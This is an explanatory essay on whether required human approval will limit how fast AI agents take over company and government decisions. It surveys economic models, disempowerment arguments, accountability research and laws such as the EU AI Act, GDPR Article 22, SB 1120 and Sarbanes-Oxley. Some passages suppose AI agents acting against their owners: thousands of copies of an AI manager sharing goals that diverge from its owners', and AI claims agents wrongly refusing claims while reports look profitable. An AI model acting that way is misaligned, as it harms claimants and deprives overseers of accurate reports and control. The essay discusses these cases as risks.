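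A more basic objection in the same blog post is that AI as capable as the paper describes wouldn't need human checkers. But a highly capable agent can still pursue something other than what its owner wanted, so skill alone doesn't remove the need for checking. The paper's definitions do, however, make human verification look more permanent than it is. When a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer turns it into an automated test, it counts in the model as work that agents can do. Human verification then includes only the checks that remain, and these could keep shrinking in number.

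Catalini himself expects this limit to shrink. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, he predicts that machines will match people's ability to deal with the unexpected in less than a decade. He hopes that people will keep up by using better tools and eventually brain-computer interfaces. If he is right about the machines, unaided human judgement will be a limit only for some years.

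In *Import AI 447*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, found the paper full of interesting ideas but wondered whether it was "theory slop". He thought some passages read like AI-generated text and that the economic theory seemed to be there "for the performance of theory", but he added that there was no real way to know. The paper's acknowledgements thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with the manuscript. The more important question is whether the paper's conclusions follow from its equations.

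### Adoption at the speed of institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they expect it to transform the economy slowly. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. A hospital can buy a diagnostic system in a month, but it may need years to decide who can overrule it and who pays when it is wrong.

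A follow-up to the paper AI as Normal Technology, published in the newsletter of the same name, argues that better AI won't remove these barriers. Its example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernise are obvious. Better computers have been available for decades, but the institutions that would have to adopt them are hard to reform.

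They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made faster, while the real bottlenecks are elsewhere, and regulation often causes them. Competition can also use up the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many arguments, each has twice as many to answer, and the case may end no sooner.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with people who see rapid adoption is about what to count. They distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which requires people to change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan similarly notes that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

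They are equally unimpressed that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Curious people will try a much-discussed app, and two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work around it. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users.

These numbers date from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how much people use AI now. The distinction still matters, because heavy use at a company like Anthropic is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or insurers will reorganise.

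Narayanan and Kapoor had first dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but in the follow-up essay they conclude there is a good reason for it. When the internet spread, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to it. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people, including managers, now have to spend much more of their time deciding whether to adopt them.

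Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs as it takes over more tasks, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay. Radiology offers some support. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. Heavy use of AI can therefore go along with more human jobs, but the extra radiologists aren't necessarily supervising AI, since the hospital may simply be doing more scans.

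How much supervision AI systems need depends partly on how predictable they are. In a later paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose two AI agents that process insurance claims are each right 95% of the time. If one makes all its mistakes on flood claims, a manager can check only those, but she has to check all of the other's work if its mistakes could turn up anywhere.

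### Replies to the "normal technology" view

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption will be slow where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. A contributor to the discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks whether a world in which chief executives defer many of their decisions to AI would be normal. Such deference would be a serious problem for the idea that people's work will shift to controlling AI, because executives who usually accept AI's recommendations may keep their titles without slowing anything down.

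Evidence about speed is hard to interpret. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, discusses research that estimates the American "AI economy" is growing by 2,000% a year, although the growth is hard to see in national output. People who expect a sudden transformation can explain this by saying that a very small sector has to multiply several times before it affects the national total. Narayanan and Kapoor can say instead that producing more AI is much easier than reorganising an economy to use it. If growth continued at that rate for a few more years and national output still barely moved, the first explanation would be much harder to defend.

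Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use AI agents even when checking falls behind, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect many organisations to hold back, especially in high-risk work. They note that most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices discourage doctors from handing decisions to AI.

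Each prediction has support in a different kind of work. He and colleagues studied a software company where human review declined, which fits the prediction that people will use AI output without checking it. Software bugs often show up quickly and developers can reverse a change, whereas a doctor's mistake may harm a patient irreversibly and lead to a lawsuit.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports a long delay better than a permanent limit, since institutions can eventually reform. They also describe their view as partly a prescription, because they think many limits on AI's power should come from outside the technology. A society that agreed might keep its approval rules long after AI was good enough to work without them.

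Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most sharply with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up its own development until it far surpasses people. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* attributes the disagreement to different views of where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superhuman AI in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on repeated exchanges between research and real-world use. If researchers have to learn from how AI is used in hospitals, courts and factories, slow adoption also slows AI development.

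Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor gave so little attention to AI that improves itself. They replied that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system. For example, a hospital would still have to change its rules before using a more intelligent diagnostic model. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

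## The case that the limit lasts only while people keep it

People who doubt that the limit will last argue that organizations impose it on themselves. If a hospital has to change its rules before it can use a better diagnostic model, its own rules are holding it back. An insurer needs someone or something to judge whether a claim is valid, because it loses money when it judges badly, but the work doesn't inherently require a person. If an AI system judges as well as the claims manager, her approval only adds a delay, and the company can keep it or drop it.

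This argument predicts that AI will learn to judge as well as managers do, and that people will stop requiring managers' approval once it no longer improves decisions. Neither prediction implies that people should stop requiring it, and some of the writers who most expect this to happen are trying to prevent it.

### A company whose managers are copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines AI replacing Google's managers as well as its engineers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees. If he split 3,000 working hours equally among them, each would get 54 seconds a year. An AI version of Pichai could oversee everyone, because Google could run as many copies as its chips allowed. The copies would replace 30,000 middle managers, review every proposed code change and answer every customer.

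Penrose's limit on growth would no longer apply to such a company, because a copied manager needs no training and can approve work from its first day. In Patel's scenario, the copies also pass what they learn to a central AI that runs the company, so the head of the company no longer has to rely on filtered reports.

Patel expects a chief executive's attention to stay expensive even if an AI does the job. One strategic decision can be worth billions, so he thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for its AI chief executive. But unlike Pichai's time, the AI's attention wouldn't be in fixed supply, because Google could buy more computing power whenever a decision deserved more thought.

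Human attention could still be scarce among the company's owners. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another person's behalf knows more than that person and may want something different. Patel expects this problem to disappear inside the company but get worse between the AI executives and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing about what the executives were doing. His prediction about the inside of the company is optimistic, because if the original AI manager wants something slightly different from what the owners want, so will all 30,000 copies.

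Shareholders could judge the company by its profits, and Patel agrees that a company's internal planning needs such an outside measure of success. But profits can mislead shareholders for a long time. An AI-run insurer that wrongly refused thousands of claims would look unusually profitable until the lawsuits arrived.

### Knowing what the owners want

An AI system could be excellent at judging claims and still know less than the claims manager about what the company's owners want. Some of this is knowledge that people pick up at work. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or just looked like them. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thinks the researcher missed that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a new training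 process for each small task in each laboratory.

Patel argues that companies are slow to adopt AI because the models of late 2025 lacked abilities that most jobs require, not, as others say, because new technology always spreads slowly. He thinks an AI that could learn on the job as people do would be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read all the company's messages and files in minutes. The company would also avoid the risk of a bad hire, because it would be adding another copy of a model it had already vetted. He expected this kind of learning to take perhaps another five to ten years to reach human level.

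He quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy straight away and argues that human-level AI could do the same. The comparison is good for jobs that anyone can be hired to do, but foreign-trained doctors often wait years for a licence to practise, however good they are. Better AI would remove delays caused by lack of skill, but not those caused by licensing.

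If people must approve AI's decisions because it lacks knowledge of the company, that need will last only until AI can acquire the knowledge. But sometimes the owners haven't decided what they want, so there is nothing yet for AI to learn. Suppose an insurer could keep more customers by paying doubtful claims, but would have to lower its dividends. An AI system can estimate both effects and even guess what the owners would choose, but the choice is still theirs. As long as companies are supposed to serve people, people will have to choose the companies' goals.

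This need may be permanent without slowing anything down, because choosing goals can take very little time. A board that spends ten days a year deciding how generous the insurer should be can give the same instructions to fifty agents or fifty thousand. The board would slow the work only if additional work kept raising questions that its instructions didn't answer. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of the coming years, describes many companies with human boards of directors and effectively no people in management.

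### Rules that become expensive to keep

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether AI could make world output grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times as fast as usual. They think growth that fast is about as likely as not this century if AI can do nearly all the work people do. One obstacle they discuss is a law barring AI from courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision. They call this an "artificial bottleneck" and think regulation is unlikely to prevent such growth, because governments and companies would have so much to gain by removing or evading it.

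Their model shows why the gains could be large even while people keep some tasks. Suppose people keep a share f of all tasks and AI can do practically unlimited amounts of the rest. Workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, and output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, and is between 0 and 1. If people keep a tenth of tasks and σ is one half, output rises a hundredfold. If they keep only a twentieth, it rises four hundredfold. Halving the number of tasks reserved for people therefore quadruples output, so the last approvals become more and more expensive to keep as AI takes over everything else.

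The same formula also gives some support to the other side. As long as people keep that tenth of tasks, output can never rise more than a hundredfold, however much AI there is. If they keep a quarter of tasks and σ is one third, it can rise only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that human decision-making will prevent explosive growth in this way, but they can't rule it out. It might happen if AI systems can't be relied on to do what people intend, because companies would then keep people in charge out of self-interest, even without a law requiring it.

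Customers might also insist on dealing with a person. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better, and some may always want a human teacher or therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that customers would want people for 5% to 10% of today's tasks. In their model, output could still grow at least a thousandfold. Because this demand is a preference, it could last for generations even as AI improves. But it would mostly limit services where customers care who does the work, and few of those customers will also care whether a person approves the provider's routine spending.

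Courts can also require a person to answer for a decision. How long that rule lasts depends more on legislators and judges than on what AI can do.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself as evidence that such rules fail. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s until the 1840s, when it gave up the policy. The ban stayed in force for decades after it had stopped working. Human approval could also remain a requirement long after people have stopped reading what they sign. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain was trying to control what foreigners built abroad, whereas a country that requires doctors to approve treatment only has to control its own hospitals.

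Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu were much more certain. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call full automation inevitable and compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. They contrast a cleaner with a better vacuum, who still has to be in the room, with a thousand robots that could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They recognise that countries have restricted nuclear power and human cloning, but argue that nuclear power has good substitutes and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, whereas AI would give large advantages quickly.

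Barnett and colleagues wrote this for their company, Mechanize, which works towards full automation, and they end it by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu also helped Patel develop his essay about automated firms, so these sources are less independent of each other than they might seem. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that technology doesn't follow a single fixed path and that people can influence which technologies they develop first.

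Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that someone will build AI able to do every job, people may not let it work without approval. The history of inventions is better evidence about whether people will build a machine than about what they will let it decide. Airliners, for example, have had autopilots for decades, but regulators still require two pilots in the cockpit.

### Giving up decisions without wanting to

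*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could hand over most decisions to AI even if nobody wanted the overall result. Companies and governments would only have to respond to their own incentives, and no AI system would have to deceive anyone or try to seize power.

As an example, the table shows invented yearly profits, in millions of dollars, for one of two competing insurers. The other insurer faces the same choice and the same profits.

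| | Its rival keeps human approval | Its rival drops human approval |
|---|---|---|
| **It keeps human approval** | 10 | 4 |
| **It drops human approval** | 14 | 8 |

Each insurer earns $4 million more by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. But when both drop it, each earns $8 million instead of $10 million, because competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers while both run a greater risk of expensive mistakes. Both would prefer that they had both kept approval, but an insurer that kept it alone would earn only $4 million.

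Kulveit and colleagues expect other incentives to add to this pressure. Investors will prefer companies that can expand without hiring people, and AI labour currently escapes many of the taxes and rules that apply to human workers. Companies and workers will also spend less on learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would worsen the shortage of human checkers that Catalini and colleagues predict.

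Governments have similar reasons to hand over decisions to AI. A state that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals, and AI administrators could work continuously without taking bribes or challenging orders. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians might still make decisions in name while AI systems advised them on which laws to pass, drafted those laws and explained existing ones. People could still review the results, but might need other AI systems to understand them. Human approval would then be a formality and would no longer slow anything down.

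They do suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to work mostly as stopgaps. The more such a law costs companies, the more reason they have to get round it. Countries that keep strict rules may also end up poorer and weaker than those that don't, so the rules would need international agreement to last.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of human influence leads to another, but few in which people notice and push back. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people must still choose to walk through. If an insurer's AI agents wrongly refused thousands of cancer patients, for example, voters might demand human approval even in companies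 that had already dropped it. The possibility of such resistance makes a smooth, one-way handover less likely, but doesn't show that the people who resist would win.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, objects that giving up approval is different from giving up wealth or formal power, because an owner could let AI agents earn money with no oversight and still own the money. Rob Wiblin raised a similar point in an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Wiblin said that if people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people. Duvenaud thinks competition would still push people out, even if everyone had an AI perfectly loyal to them.

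Formal power can also become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, although the King doesn't decide how the government spends it. But this disagreement is mostly about what people would lose by giving up approval. Both sides expect AI to make most decisions eventually, so neither offers much support for a lasting limit on how fast AI takes over.

The reply gives a better reason to expect some approval to survive at the top. It argues that a few countries and companies will lead in AI, and that their leaders will have strong reasons not to lose control. They will also deal with each other repeatedly. In the insurance example, each company could then keep human approval for as long as its rival did, since dropping it would gain $4 million once and lose $2 million in every later year. A handful of AI companies can maintain such an agreement more easily than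 thousands of insurers can, because one insurer among thousands might drop approval without anyone noticing.

### Whether companies should drop approval

Barnett and colleagues want full automation to come sooner because they think it will bring great wealth and medical cures that extend billions of lives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also favours handing over decisions, provided the AI systems reliably want what people want, and compares keeping people in charge of such systems to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar prediction but fear the result could be a permanent catastrophe. The prediction alone doesn't settle what companies should do. If AI can judge a company's claims better than its managers can, that company may benefit from no longer requiring managers' approval, but if every company does the same, people may have too little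 influence over the economy.

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, gives companies more limited advice. In an excerpt from his book *No One Works Here*, titled *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI* (2026), he tells them to stop requiring a person's approval for "decisions that a machine could have made yesterday", such as price adjustments, the routing of supplies and customer support queries. He wants to save people's time for situations that need distinctively human abilities, or where leaving a decision to AI could do serious harm even with safeguards. The book's publisher describes this as a move from doing the work to designing its intent.

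Cheek sees much of management as a response to human limitations. Companies created hierarchies because one person couldn't manage a thousand people, and added middle managers because there was no other way to pass information along. When a decision has to pass through these layers, the market may have changed by the time anyone acts on it. Adding AI agents at the bottom would leave this delay in place, so Cheek wants companies to redesign the organisation as well.

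To show that removing people can be safe, he describes emergency brakes that stop a car before the driver has noticed any danger, when waiting for human approval could kill someone. But engineers tested and approved the braking system, including when it should act, long before it was installed in anyone's car. An insurer could have its managers test and approve a policy for small claims in the same way, then let agents apply it thousands of times. This would still use human attention, but the amount would depend on how often the policy changed, not on how many claims came in.

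Brakes are also unusually easy to test, because engineers know within seconds whether the car stopped in time. Cheek acknowledges that approval is harder to remove when a company first introduces an agent. Employees may spend longer auditing its work than they would have spent doing it themselves, which he calls the "reliability tax". He expects the companies that persevere to reach what he calls trust-based autonomy, where people have come to trust agents enough to let them act alone.

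How long a company needs managers to check an AI agent's work depends on how soon mistakes come to light. A month of auditing may be enough to show which customer questions the agent can answer by itself. For refused claims, the same audit would show only whether the managers agreed with the agent, and they might both be wrong.

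## The case for keeping a person answerable, and what the law requires

When the claims manager approves an AI agent's mistaken refusal of a claim, her approval does not protect the claimant. Supporters of human approval think it is still worth having, because the claimant can demand an explanation from someone who, unlike the agent, could lose a job or a licence.

People who hold this view would keep requiring human approval even if that slowed growth, although in Erdil and Besiroglu's model the amount of growth lost rises steeply as AI takes over everything else.

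### The responsibility gap

The best-known philosophical argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, which is reasonable as long as the manufacturer or operator can predict its behavior. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle, so Matthias argues that blaming them would be unfair. He called the result a responsibility gap and thought society could either accept it or give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

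Human approval can make it fair to blame a manager for a bad refusal, but only if she reads the agent's draft, has enough information to judge it, and can stop it. If she signs two hundred drafts unread, the company has somebody to blame, but she knew no more about those decisions than the manufacturer did. Matthias's argument therefore supports spending human time on each case, but gives little support to a rule that only requires a name on the form.

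The law can also deal with part of the gap more simply. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes and manufacturers pay for defective products, often without proof that they could have foreseen the harm. A court could make an insurer compensate every wrongly refused claimant in the same way. That would settle who pays, but companies can treat compensation as a cost of doing business, and they can't go to prison. The claimant also still wouldn't get an explanation from someone who can be cross-examined in court. An AI agent can write out its reasons, but it faces no penalty if they are false.

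### Errors that repeat, and the power to refuse

A thousand copies of one AI agent handling claims will all keep making the same mistake until somebody notices, whereas a thousand human claims handlers would each make different ones.

Suppose a claims agent misreads a clause about flood damage and wrongly refuses 2% of all claims. If the manager reads fifty randomly chosen drafts a week and recognises the error whenever she sees it, she has a 64% chance of catching it in the first week, whether the agents produce 250 drafts a week or 25,000. But if the company sends out refusals without waiting for her, five people receive a wrong one that week in the first case and 500 in the second. If she reads every refusal before it goes out, she stops all the wrong ones.

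The danger of repeated errors is therefore a good reason to have someone who reads a sample of cases and can halt the system. It justifies having a person approve every case only where the harm done before a halt would be serious or irreversible.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how automation can spread an error. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual tax records, dividing each person's annual income evenly across the year. As a result, people with irregular work appeared to have been overpaid and received demands for money they did not owe. The automated scheme reached about 20,000 discrepancies a week, up from about 20,000 a year when officials checked them by hand.

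Supporters of human approval also worry about who controls institutions. A government that wants to do something unlawful usually needs thousands of officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or tell a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI administrators could carry out orders without question. Keeping people in these jobs preserves their power to refuse, but only if there are many of them and they handle real decisions, because a single official who signs for a million automated decisions is much easier to replace.

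Robodebt is less encouraging, because officials had the power to object and some did, but their objections did not stop their superiors for years. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful, and the scheme went ahead anyway and ran until 2019.

### Blame without control

The person who signs can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame in a moral crumple zone, which protects the reputation of the technology.

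In 2009 an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off without warning. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised because the automation normally did it, and they stalled the plane. They did make mistakes, but blaming only the pilots gives nobody a reason to change the automation.

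The claims manager could end up in a similar position. If the company expects her to approve 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, but she needs forty-five. When one leads to a lawsuit, the company can point to her signature and say that a qualified person approved the decision. Holding her responsible would be fair only if the company had given her the time to judge the draft and the authority to hold it back.

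This is a serious problem for the argument from the responsibility gap. When a rule requires a signature, companies can easily find someone to take the blame, but it is much harder to put someone actually in control. Employers that care mainly about legal protection will settle for getting the signature.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies public policy and algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks many oversight rules make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He found that the policies depend on people supervising algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests they can't do. People often accept bad recommendations, and when they overrule an algorithm, they frequently make the decision worse.

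His second criticism is that the rules let a government agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm answer its critics by promising that an official will review each result. The promise makes the algorithm look acceptable without improving it, and lets both the agency and the company that sold it avoid responsibility. Without the oversight rule, the agency might have had to justify using the algorithm.

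The problem also arises in private companies. Green told the Financial Times that the people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and tight schedules (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) finds that American policymakers are nevertheless making human review their default safeguard for AI in government, and doubts that having a person look at the output is enough to preserve accountability.

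Green would make institutions responsible instead of individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would get to review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

Under Green's proposal, reviewing an algorithm before adoption might take thousands of hours, but the number would be the same whether the algorithm then made ten thousand decisions or ten million. The proposal could therefore delay adoption considerably without limiting how much work AI did afterwards. It is also less suited to problems that appear later, such as a claimant whose circumstances nobody anticipated or an updated model that behaves differently from the one the public reviewed.

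His criticism is strongest against rules that require only that a human be present. A rule that guaranteed reviewers enough time, or barred an agency from acting until reviewers had examined the evidence, would answer part of it. Such a rule would also be far more expensive to follow, and most laws now in force don't require that much.

### Europe: oversight by design

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including AI that sorts job applicants or sets prices for health insurance. The current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Developers must also enable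 overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context, but does not generally require anyone to approve individual decisions. One person might therefore supervise thousands of decisions in one setting and only a few in another. Much will depend on what regulators count as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is still hard to define when oversight works, or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

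The article requires human time on every case only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

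### Europe: the ban on purely automated decisions

An older European rule comes closer to requiring a person's time. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

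SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman whom the court calls OQ asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. The company told her the score but kept its detailed method secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that calculating the score was therefore already a decision under Article 22, even though the bank formally decided on the loan. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by dividing the process between them. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

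Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that this conclusion depended on a finding of fact about how banks used the scores. If the claims manager accepts 99% of the agents' refusals, a court might decide that the agents are making the decisions, even if she signs each one. But she would also accept 99% if the drafts were excellent and she read them all carefully, so the rate of agreement alone can't show whether her involvement is real. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) suggests also assessing the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

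Article 22 has broad exceptions. A company can automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result, so the company needs human time only for disputed cases. The exceptions are narrower for health data, which an insurer can generally use in such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

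### The United States: refusals, reports and boards

California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Its law SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide what is medically necessary, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

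This requires human time for every refusal, but insurers generally read the law as letting software approve care automatically. They also have to meet response deadlines, so they can't leave refusals in a queue until a physician is free. A shortage of physicians would therefore limit how much care an AI-assisted insurer could refuse but barely affect how much it could approve, which few people outside the industry would consider a bottleneck.

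The law doesn't set a minimum time for each review, so physicians can sign quickly. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. SB 1120's requirement to consider each patient's circumstances makes such bulk sign-offs harder to defend, but someone still has to discover them.

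The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US federal law, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must confirm that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to twenty years. The executives have to review each report but not individual transactions, and the number of reports doesn't rise with the number of sales.

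Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are incorporated, requires even less of anyone's time. Every director must be a natural person, so an AI system can't sit on a company's board. But directors can leave daily management to others, and courts rarely hold them liable for poor oversight unless they acted in bad faith. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees or carefully chosen experts. It describes those experts as persons, so a director who relied directly on an AI agent's analysis might not get the same protection.

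These differences matter more as the amount of work grows. The table uses invented figures to estimate the human hours each rule would require in a year.

| Rule | Assumption | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, biometric matches | Two people spend 5 minutes each on every match | 1,667 | 16,667 |
| GDPR, no exception applies | A person spends 45 minutes on every decision | 7,500 | 75,000 |
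| GDPR, contract or consent exception | 2% of people ask for a 45-minute review | 150 | 1,500 |
| SB 1120 | A physician spends 20 minutes on each refusal, and 10% of requests lead to one | 333 | 3,333 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Two executives spend 50 hours each on four reports | 400 | 400 |
| Delaware | Ten directors spend 200 hours each | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Under the first four rules, ten times as many cases need ten times as many hours of review, so the supply of qualified people limits how much work AI can complete. Better tools can raise the limit by reducing the minutes per case, unless a court decides the review is no longer meaningful. The last two rules don't limit the number of cases. Article 14's general requirement may or may not limit it, depending on how regulators interpret the requirement.

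Liability can still use up other people's time indirectly. A chief executive who could go to prison for signing a false report may insist that employees check the figures first, and companies spent heavily on internal controls after 2002. But the executive can choose how the figures are checked. If AI systems became more reliable than employees at checking accounts, fear of prison would give the executive a reason to use them.

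### What insurers will cover

An executive might accept responsibility for work that nobody has read if an insurer would pay for the mistakes. In 2025 several insurers became less willing to do so. The Financial Times reported in November that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought permission from American regulators to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, also prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

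The insurers are concerned partly because copies of one model fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI mistake. If the mistakes are independent, an insurer covering all the companies expects to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and one flaw affects every copy, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much money in reserve.

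This complicates the idea, raised earlier in connection with Catalini and colleagues, that the capacity to absorb losses can grow as fast as investors will fund it. Investors would have to cover rare disasters as well as average losses, and would charge for the added risk. Companies using a variety of models would be cheaper to insure.

Other insurers sell cover for AI performance. The German reinsurer Munich Re has done so since 2018, and in 2025 some underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed with a start-up called Armilla, for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. Armilla assesses a model before the insurers cover it, and a policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse than it did in that assessment. Such a policy depends on measured performance and doesn't need a person to approve each decision.

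Insurance could therefore push companies toward human approval or away from it. A company whose policy excludes AI bears the losses itself, which gives it a reason to keep people checking. An insurer that offers specialist cover may care more about test results than about who signed. An insurer could also make human approval a condition of cover, which would impose a limit without legislation. It could drop the condition at the next renewal, usually a year later.

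### How fast the rules change

Legislatures are slower, but they can act within months. Accounting fraud at Enron, an energy company, helped bring about Sarbanes-Oxley, which was in force less than eight months after the company filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The law's certification requirement has lasted more than twenty years.

The AI Act's oversight rules changed about as quickly in the other direction. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes them as the first formal amendments to the Act.

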